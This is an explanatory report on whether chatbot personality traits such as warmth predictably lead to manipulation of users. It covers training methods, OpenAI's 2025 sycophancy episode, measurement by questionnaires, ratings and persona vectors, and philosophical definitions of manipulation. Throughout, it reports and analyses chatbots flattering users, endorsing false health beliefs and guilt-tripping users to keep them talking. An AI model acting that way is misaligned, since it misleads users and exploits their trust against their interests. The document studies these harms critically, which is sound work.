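# Whether AI personality features predictably produce manipulative behaviour toward users

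## The claim and what is needed to judge it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Each chatbot has a recognisable manner that tends to carry over from one conversation to the next. For example, when a user asks for help with a job interview, one chatbot may start with encouragement and another with a checklist. A personality feature is a lasting, measurable tendency of this kind, such as warmth or assertiveness, whether or not the system has an inner life.

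The claim is that a chatbot's personality is a design choice, and that some personalities predictably lead chatbots to manipulate users, meaning to influence them by bypassing or corrupting their reasoning. In *The Influence of AI Personality on User Compliance and Ethical Behavior* (April 2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues called personality "a deliberate and testable design choice" and argued that developers who build in persuasive traits should not be able to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They proposed an experiment to test the idea but had no results yet.

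### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot's manner starts with human writing. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words of books, articles and forum threads, and doing that well requires it to imitate many sorts of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the result as a repertoire of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is, but Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* lends it some support. A persona is the whole character that a system presents. In all three models tested, the internal direction that explained the most variation between personas ran from consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts and hermits at the other.

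If a model learns its manner from human text, it may learn other habits along with it. People who want to seem kind soften hard truths and tell white lies, so a model trained to sound kind could learn to do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then used the rewritten text to fine-tune five models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples. Warmth here is the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendly intent. It rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off.

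Other training methods start from a description of the character instead of sample replies. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a sycophantic one (sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the case supports). A larger model wrote replies in character, and training pushed a smaller model towards those replies and away from its own. The smaller model then produced thousands of texts about its new character, plus conversations with a copy of itself, and was trained on these too. The method worked on three freely available models, all small by current standards, so developers with far less money than OpenAI can give a model the manner they choose.

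Large companies add human ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update in April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks can favour agreeable replies, and together with other changes the new signal weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy. The model began to flatter users, which OpenAI had not intended. Developers can check for such effects beforehand with the software from *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the personality traits that a given set of ratings encourages.

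After training, a company can still adjust a model's manner through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI used this method to reduce the April flattery before fully restoring the older version, which took about a day. Changing the system prompt is quick, but its effects are fairly shallow. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in the system prompt reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning for it. Maiya and colleagues found that trained personas held up better than prompted ones against prompts designed to break them.

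Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth themselves, using settings that Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a request for interview tips might bring a reply that begins "You've got this" when warmth is set to "More", and a neutral sentence about company research and practised answers when it is set to "Less". The help page says that the settings change the "vibe" but not ChatGPT's capabilities, an assumption that the warmth experiment puts in doubt.

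Calling an AI's personality features "deliberate" overstates the case for some of them. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and added that such qualities "can have unintended side effects". Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared 309,815 conversations and found more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic had not deliberately chosen these differences and could not yet explain them. But the claim requires only that a company can measure a feature before release and change it, which the methods above make plausible.

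### Why companies choose warm manners

People like warm chatbots and come back to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the April 2025 version of ChatGPT. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, people preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

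The pressure continued after the rollback. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a June 2026 update that made the default model more conversational.

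This evidence does not show that warmth is manipulative. A kind answer may well serve a frightened or grieving person better than a curt one, and OpenAI says it watches return visits because they show the product is useful. The commercial record explains why warm versions prevail, but not how they affect people.

### From design to harm

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be warmer, and a user asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify the idea as a hoax. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary of the warmth experiment, gives a sample of what a warmer model might reply: that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Here the training has changed the answer, but it is a separate question whether the user believes it, and another whether the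 belief does any harm, for example because the user coughs instead of calling an ambulance.

There are thus three links to establish: from design choice to model behaviour, from model behaviour to user response, and from user response to harm. They need different evidence but are easily confused. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how models answer, but not whether anyone believed the answers. Anthropic notes that it measured the values in Claude's responses and not their impact on users. Despite its title, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, bases its scores on 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, which a language model graded and human experts spot-checked. This is a large body of evidence about model behaviour, but it includes no users whose beliefs or welfare could have changed.

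OpenAI's A/B test recorded one kind of user response, which was returning daily. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. An AI's manner therefore clearly matters to people, but neither returning nor grieving establishes that anything bypassed their reasoning.

Harm is even harder to attribute to a personality feature. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. In its own analysis after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI put the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, or about 560,000 people. But some of those people would have fallen ill without a chatbot, and the counts don't show how many, or whether a less warm manner would have prevented the other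 cases. The MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the model's behaviour and the user's can both influence how people fare, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to the model's design.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for regulating personality features runs like this:

1. The features are stable and measurable.
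2. Changing them makes a model mislead users or bypass their reasoning.
3. This moves users against their own interests.
4. The same holds for new models, tasks and users, so a developer can know it in advance.
5. A harm that a developer can know in advance justifies a rule.

Measuring personality looks like the easiest part of judging the claim. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a validated test that researchers applied to 18 models. It is less certain that the traits are stable. In Anthropic's data, the warmest of three Claude models was only 0.17 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) warmer than the average conversation. A gap that small predicts little about any single chat, although it could add up over millions.

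The warmth study provides experimental evidence that a model's manner can lead it to mislead users. However, it mostly counted wrong answers, and a wrong answer is not in itself manipulation. A model that gets a trivia question wrong in a friendly tone has misinformed the user, but showing that it bypassed the user's judgement requires a further argument.

Judging premise 3 requires studying people as well as models. It also requires some standard of what those people's interests are, since influence is not always objectionable. Few would object, for example, if a patient saw a doctor because a warm chatbot urged it.

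The argument is most likely to become outdated where it depends on knowing the effects in advance. All five models in the warmth study lost accuracy, which suggests a general pattern, but they date from 2024, and by June 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine frontier models and found that the effect of tailoring responses to a user depends on the role the model is playing. A finding about advice-giving may therefore not carry over to debate.

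The last premise is a value judgement, which no experiment can settle. Someone could accept all the facts and still think that the comfort warm chatbots give outweighs the damage, or that a warning label would be enough. The argument could also fail in part and still support some measures. If warmth makes models less accurate but users disregard the errors, there is still a case for accuracy tests before release, though not for a rule against manipulation.

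### Reading the numbers

The same result can look large or small depending on which statistic a study reports. If an error rate rises from 4% to 9%, it increases by 5 percentage points, or 125% in relative terms. A rise from 35% to 40% is also 5 points, but a relative increase of only 14%. In the warmth study, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the average relative increase was 60.3%. The Oxford Internet Institute describes warm models as "about 40% more likely" to reinforce false beliefs, while the article reports that they made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users voiced a false belief.

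An odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an error rate of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Ibrahim and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 0.4266 for warmth training, which converts to an odds ratio of about 1.53 (*e* raised to the power 0.4266). Multiplying 0.25 by 1.53 gives odds of 0.38, or an error rate of about 27.7%, so a 53% increase in the odds is a 38% increase in the error rate. The same odds ratio would raise an error rate of 4% to only 6%.

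Correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two models rank five traits in the same order of preference, their rank correlation is 1. Swapping one neighbouring pair in one ranking lowers it to 0.9, and reversing the whole order makes it −1. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how strongly each of three models preferred them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before character training and 0.87 afterwards, so models from different companies had come to prefer more similar traits.

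A correlation does not show what causes what. In the research by OpenAI and MIT that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have hurt them, or people who were already struggling may have talked to the chatbot more.

Random assignment deals with this problem. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 users are lonely. Lonely users follow bad advice 20% of the time and the others 4%, whatever the chatbot's manner. If users choose their own version, and 250 lonely users and 250 others pick the warm one, 60 of those 500 (12%) follow bad advice. Only 50 of the 500 who pick the neutral version are lonely, and 28 of the 500 (5.6%) follow bad advice. The warm version appears to double the risk, although it has no effect. If a coin toss decides instead, each version gets about 150 lonely users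 and 350 others. About 44 people in each group (8.8%) then follow bad advice, and the false effect disappears. Real coin tosses rarely split people so evenly, but the remaining differences are due to chance and tend to shrink as the groups grow.

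## What a personality feature is in an AI system, and how it is measured

A chatbot's personality features show only in what it writes, such as how readily it praises, hedges, apologises or contradicts. Researchers disagree about which patterns to look for. Most use the Big Five, the standard model of human personality, which consists of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and emotional instability). Others start from the way chatbots write. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot along eight dimensions that earlier researchers had derived for OpenAI's GPT-3, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Subservience has no exact equivalent in the Big Five, and it bears more directly on flattery than extraversion does.

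A developer can measure how agreeable its model is in four ways. A personality questionnaire captures how the model describes itself, and user ratings capture the impression it makes. Counting words or actions in transcripts captures what the model did, and measuring its internal activity captures something about how it produced a reply. For the first premise to hold, at least one of these methods must give consistent results that carry over to real conversations.

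### Giving a model a personality test

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports the 18-model test mentioned earlier, the fullest attempt to validate questionnaires for language models. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in December 2025. GPT-4o is the best-known model tested.

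Their main test has 300 short statements, which the model rates on a five-point scale. Each prompt asked the model to answer in keeping with a short biography (for example, of someone who likes to remodel homes), then gave one statement and the possible answers. The researchers used 50 biographies, five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale, which made 1,250 versions of every statement. They varied the prompts deliberately because their statistical analysis needed a spread of scores. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They recorded the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write out an answer.

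They then tested whether the scores were reliable, meaning that models answered statements about the same trait consistently. A model that rates itself as talkative should not also rate itself as silent. A common measure of this consistency, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1. Google's Flan-PaLM 62B, which was trained to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on this and similar measures. Alpha for the same model without that training ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the trait.

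A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also checked validity in three ways:

- **Convergent validity:** scores should agree with those for the same trait on a different test, here the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for the untrained PaLM 62B.
- **Discriminant validity:** that correlation should exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28.
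- **Criterion validity:** scores should relate to other qualities as they do in people. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for instance, so a model with a high agreeableness score should score low on an aggression test.

Larger models with instruction training generally did well on these checks, and models without it mostly failed.

The next experiment tested whether prompts could set a trait to a chosen level. The researchers combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to make nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models, the level in the prompt and the test score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied more between models. From the lowest level to the highest, Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 of a possible 4 points, while the much smaller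 Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by 0.78. Prompts gave less control when they set all five traits at once.

These results compare questionnaires only with other questionnaires. To test whether the scores predicted anything else, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media updates using the same personality prompts, then used separate software to rate the personality expressed in the text. The questionnaire scores correlated with the software's ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

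That result is strong but narrow. The same prompts produced both the test scores and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious gives anxious answers and writes anxious posts, so the correlation shows that it can follow a description consistently in two formats. It doesn't reveal much about a chatbot's default manner, or about how the chatbot would treat a user who is wrong. The only task was also writing standalone posts, not holding a conversation.

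### Agreeing with everything

Personality questionnaires usually include opposed statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", to catch people who agree with everything. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used such pairs to measure what they call agree bias. They reversed the scores on the opposed statements by subtracting them from 6, then compared the average scores for the two kinds of statement. Someone who gives the extraverted statement a 5 and the introverted one a 1 scores 5 on both after the reversal, and has a bias of 0. Someone who gives both a 4 scores 4 and 2, and has a bias of 2.

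The average bias was close to zero among just over a million people who had taken the test online. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is within the human range but higher than 89% of people.

Sühr and colleagues also found that the three models' answers to a Big Five test did not form the five fairly clean groups, one for each trait, that people's answers do. This held even when the researchers gave the models varied personas. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance, the property that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same pattern of answers whichever population they belong to. Without it, a score of 4 may mean something different for a model than for a person. *Position* (2025) concludes that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have a personality at all.

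These were 2023 models, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores became more reliable with size and training, so the agreement problem may have shrunk. Sensitivity to how a test is presented has been harder to remove. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues put the same questions to openly available models in 250 different orders, with the randomness in the models' word choice set to the minimum. Larger models were more consistent, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Having models reason before answering mostly increased the variation. Rewriting the questions to suit a chatbot, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", did not reduce it.

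A trait score averages several questions, which cancels out some of this variation, but a study can still easily miss the variation altogether. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 20 times each. The trait scores had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 in people, and they concluded that each model had a stable personality score. But repeating a test with the questions in the same order cannot show whether the answers depend on that order. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figures measure how much people differ from one another rather than how much one person's answers vary between sittings.

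### Self-description and behaviour

Even a steady score would be of little use to a regulator if it did not match the model's behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 models with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, word associations measured stereotyping, and questions about the models' confidence in their own answers measured honesty. To measure sycophancy, the study had each model judge a moral dilemma alone, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and checked whether it changed its judgement.

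About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links were in that direction, so some large models may follow the human pattern more closely. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

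Han and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable. Agreeableness scores from the models' self-report questionnaires clearly identified which models had received the prompt, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied somewhat across three wordings of the persona, and the largest sycophancy coefficient was 0.32, so a small effect is possible. Other researchers have used different methods to test whether agreeableness predicts sycophancy.

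One possible explanation is that human personality terms don't suit chatbots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new questionnaire items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The test's internal consistency was excellent, with alphas of at least 0.93.

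Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. For the same five traits, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and machine ratings of each model correlated at 0.51 on average, so there were real differences between the models. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with verbosity a partial exception at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, the estimates for single traits are rough, but the average is precise enough to rule out even a moderate overall relationship.

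A prompted trait can still change what a model does. After measuring their three models' personalities, Sakai and colleagues had the models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each model played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five fixed strategies, including one that always defected and one that copied the model's previous move.

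Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When the researchers set it to the minimum of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating entirely, whatever their opponent did. At the maximum of 5, GPT-4o cooperated more even with opponents that exploited it, and earned fewer points than under any other setting. GPT-5's cooperation with these opponents increased less. The other four traits made little difference, except for extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a weaker effect than agreeableness.

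The wording of the prompts explains much of the contrast with *The Personality Illusion*. For an agreeableness of 5, the prompt described the model as "highly cooperative and trusting", and for an agreeableness of 1, it said the model strongly prioritised self-interest. The model then had to choose between actions labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the description was close to an instruction about how to play. The experiment shows that models act on such descriptions and that newer ones do so more selectively, but the opponents were short computer programs, not users. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*, adds that the findings may not hold for other models, or even for other versions of the same ones, because developers shape how each behaves.

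### Ratings and counts

Researchers can measure some features, such as warmth, only by asking users what they infer or by predicting their answers. Experimenters also need user ratings for a treatment check, which tests whether participants perceived the intended personality. A trial of an authoritative chatbot failed this check.

People often disagree about a single reply. In Contreras's study, agreement between raters was modest, and each model's score became usable only after averaging, typically over 37 ratings. Language models are cheaper judges, but their verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely (a correlation of 0.87) than people's did (0.44). On responsiveness, the self-descriptions of the models being rated matched the machine ratings much better (0.53) than the human ones (0.18). A company that checked its questionnaire only against machine judges could therefore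 conclude that the test worked when users would disagree.

Counting is transparent, and anyone with the transcripts can repeat it, but the thing counted may not be the trait. Contreras compiled a list of phrases that signal refusal, expecting guarded models to use them more. The correlation with human ratings of guardedness was −0.42, meaning that models that used more of these phrases tended to be rated less guarded, and Contreras discarded the measure. Counts work better for clear events, such as a model correcting a false statement.

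Both methods can also reveal changes during a conversation that a questionnaire would miss. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with pronounced traits described themselves almost identically at the 6th and 18th turns, but observers' ratings of how strongly the character came through fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points between those turns, depending on the format of the prompt. A warm or assertive manner that a test detects in the first reply may therefore be weaker or stronger by the tenth.

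### Persona vectors

The fourth method looks inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. It serves as a steering vector when someone adds it to the activations, or subtracts it, to strengthen or weaken the trait. Anthropic researchers set out the method in 2025, and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives a compact version:

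1. Write two opposing system prompts, one that induces the trait ("be agreeable") and one that inhibits it ("be disagreeable").
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each prompt. In *Persona Matters* (2026), there were 20 questions per trait.
3. Record the activations at a given layer while the model answers, and average them separately for the two sets of replies.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector.

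This invented example uses two activations instead of thousands. If the agreeable replies average (3, 1) and the disagreeable ones (1, 2), subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, −1). To monitor the trait as the model answers a new user, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add the results. If the activations are (1.5, 1.5), the total is 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−1) = 1.5. The same calculation gives 5 for the average agreeable reply and 0 for the average disagreeable one, so this reply is closer to the disagreeable average.

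To steer the model, add a multiple of the vector:

new activations = old activations + *α* × persona vector

With a strength (*α*) of 0.5, the activations become (2.5, 1), and the reading rises from 1.5 to 4. A negative *α* lowers the reading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests this as a way to suppress unwanted traits that a model has picked up in fine-tuning, without retraining it.

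The method applies to many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53, at steering strengths of up to 2.5. The method also does not depend on one particular set of prompts. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors remained effective when different language models had written the opposing prompts. But the choice of layer and strength matters, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that strong steering can make the text less coherent.

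A persona vector has the advantage of not relying on the model's account of itself. But it captures every systematic difference between the two sets of replies, so if the agreeable replies are also longer, the vector will partly measure length. It still needs to be checked against the model's behaviour. Only people with access to a model's inner workings can use it, which for ChatGPT or Claude means the developer or an evaluator the developer has given access. It also doesn't show how people react to the model, although one trial has applied steering vectors to the chatbots its participants used.

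### When an agreeable model disagrees

Suppose a model scores 4.6 out of 5 for agreeableness. A user writes that they have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine, and asks the model to confirm that this was sensible. The model says it is glad they feel well, explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, and urges them to call their doctor today.

The score and the reply are compatible because agreeableness in the Big Five Inventory mostly means being kind, forgiving and trusting. Only one of its nine items mentions going along with others, and none is about endorsing a false belief. Users might well rate this reply as warm, and a persona vector for agreeableness might also give a high reading. A count of corrections would include this reply, since the model told the user something they did not want to hear.

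A regulator who wants to stop models misleading users should therefore rely on the count of false beliefs a model endorses, provided that people have checked what the count includes. Suppose that testers put 100 false beliefs to this model and it endorses 4, while a brusquer model, with an agreeableness score of 3.4, endorses 15. A limit on agreeableness would penalise the safer model because the limit would be based on politeness. Serapio-García argues in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that there is no point in setting rules without knowing what one is measuring.

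The other methods have narrower uses. Ratings can establish whether users perceive a model as warm, and persona vectors can alert a developer to a change before users complain. A questionnaire is easy enough to run for a first look, but its results are too weak to support a finding against a company. Testers must repeat behavioural tests for each new version of a model, and must run them in long conversations as well as on single replies. If they do, a developer can measure a personality feature well enough to satisfy the first premise, but only for the version and situations it has tested.

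## What counts as manipulation, and how it differs from persuasion, deception and flattery

Someone who wants a friend to cancel a trip can give reasons, such as the cost. They can also exaggerate the dangers, sulk, nag or make the friend feel guilty. Most people would call that last tactic manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026).

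Persuasion in the broad sense is any attempt to change what people believe or do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, as when a robber points a gun. Deception gives people false beliefs. Most writers treat it as one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also use the truth, for example by reminding a partner of an old wrong during an argument. Flattery between people is insincere praise. It is unclear whether a chatbot can be sincere, so the definition of sycophancy depends instead on whether the praise is deserved.

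Four invented cases help to compare the definitions:

- **Praise:** A user asks for an opinion on a plan to spend their savings on a café, in a street that already has three. The chatbot calls the plan inspired, because its training rewarded approval.
- **Plea:** A user says goodnight to an AI companion, which begs them to stay because it will be lonely.
- **False confidence:** A user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot has no means of checking and says they certainly are, which is false.
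- **Unwelcome truth:** As in the earlier example, a chatbot warmly tells a user that it was not sensible to stop taking their blood pressure tablets.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions they can usually rely on. Graphic warnings on cigarette packs are not hidden, because smokers can guess why they are there. They would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. The only strict requirement is that someone intentionally hides the influence. The influence works by exploiting a weakness, such as a cognitive bias or an insecurity, and is more worrying when it is tailored to one person's weaknesses.

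The reasoning is that people who know about an influence can take it into account, so the decision remains their own. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are not manipulating them, because the temptation is open. Other friends, who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol in the hope that the person will see them and stay sober, are manipulating them, even though this leads to the better decision.

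Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She may know what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues reply that if she could not resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she merely acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it means that much of what people ordinarily call emotional blackmail is not manipulation, and neither is the companion's plea whenever the user can see its purpose.

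Klenk also objects that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend on whether the victim notices. On that view, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to their pride, the salesman hasn't manipulated them. Susser and colleagues accept this because they think manipulation occurs only when it succeeds. Klenk worries that governments might then prefer to teach users to spot tricks rather than restrain the companies that use them.

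### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. The relevant standards are those the influencer thinks apply to the other person, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred.

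This account explains why an emotional appeal can be fair. Describing starving children vividly is not manipulation if the speaker wants the listener to care as much as the facts warrant. A guilt trip is manipulation because the guilt is excessive, whether or not the target notices the tactic. Nagging fits less well, since it can wear people down without giving them a false belief or a misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) covers such pressure by including choices that people make against their better judgement. An example would be a user who knows it is time to sleep but stays to comfort an AI companion.

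In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of her account, Barnhill finds Noggle's definition too broad. She imagines an adviser telling a president that starting a war will win him re-election. The president becomes far too self-interested, and so falls short of an ideal, but Barnhill considers this advice rather than manipulation. She considers it manipulation if the adviser instead flatters him as brave enough to make tough decisions. She explains that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically do not serve their interests, or probably do not in the circumstances.

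The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits the person manipulated. In another of Barnhill's examples, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient by flirting with him to get him to take his heart medicine, even though he benefits. By this standard, a company could not show that a tactic isn't manipulative just by showing that it helped users. The draft also excludes plain lies and intimidation from manipulation, though Barnhill concedes that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc.

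### Careless influence

Klenk's alternative has two conditions, both about the influencer. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something; and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A person can care whether someone has good reasons to do something and still manipulate them into doing it. A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed but use a trick because it works better than explaining. The trick is manipulative, though perhaps permissible. The same goes for an app notification that a company would send whether or not it gave users a reason to come back.

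This definition suits products that companies tune for engagement. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in 2025 rewarded replies that users liked, for whatever reason. But OpenAI also rewarded correctness, so it did not disregard reasons altogether. Klenk holds that an action is either manipulative or not, so the definition is hard to apply to this mixture of aims.

The definition also covers much ordinary selling, since few sellers care whether their methods show buyers what reasons they have. Klenk accepts this because, on his account, manipulation need not be wrong. A regulator who adopted the definition would need a further test to tell harmful manipulation from harmless manipulation.

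### Where the definitions disagree

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Faulty state against self-interest (Barnhill) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Only if someone meant to hide the influence | Yes, if the influencer thinks the plan is bad | Yes on the same condition, since overconfidence rarely pays | Yes, if training rewarded approval regardless of merit |
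| Plea | Not if the user sees what it is for | Yes, if the influencer thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Yes on the same condition, since needless guilt rarely helps | Yes, if its only purpose is to keep users talking |
| False confidence | Only if someone meant to mislead | No, if the error is honest | No, and the draft excludes even plain lies | Yes, if the tone is meant to convince regardless of evidence |
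| Unwelcome truth | No | No | No | No, unless the warmth is there only to win users over |

All four accounts can classify the unwelcome truth as non-manipulative, so none of them implies that warmth is manipulative in itself. They differ most on praise and false confidence, where the classification depends on what someone meant, thought or cared about.

For praise, testers can partly replace that question with one about behaviour. They can show the chatbot the same café plan but say a stranger wrote it. If it now points out the three competitors, it could assess the plan accurately but gave the plan's author a different assessment. In the medicines case, the chatbot might give everyone the same false answer, which looks more like ignorance, although its certainty would still need explaining.

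### Does manipulation need intent?

Even among people, manipulation may need less intent than some definitions require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously. Young children also seem able to manipulate before they can form complicated intentions. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it is enough intent for manipulation.

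Software raises the question more sharply. Suppose that an algorithm tries many versions of an app and keeps those that hold users' attention longest. It may settle on features that people would call manipulative if a designer had picked them. The encyclopedia sets out five possible responses:

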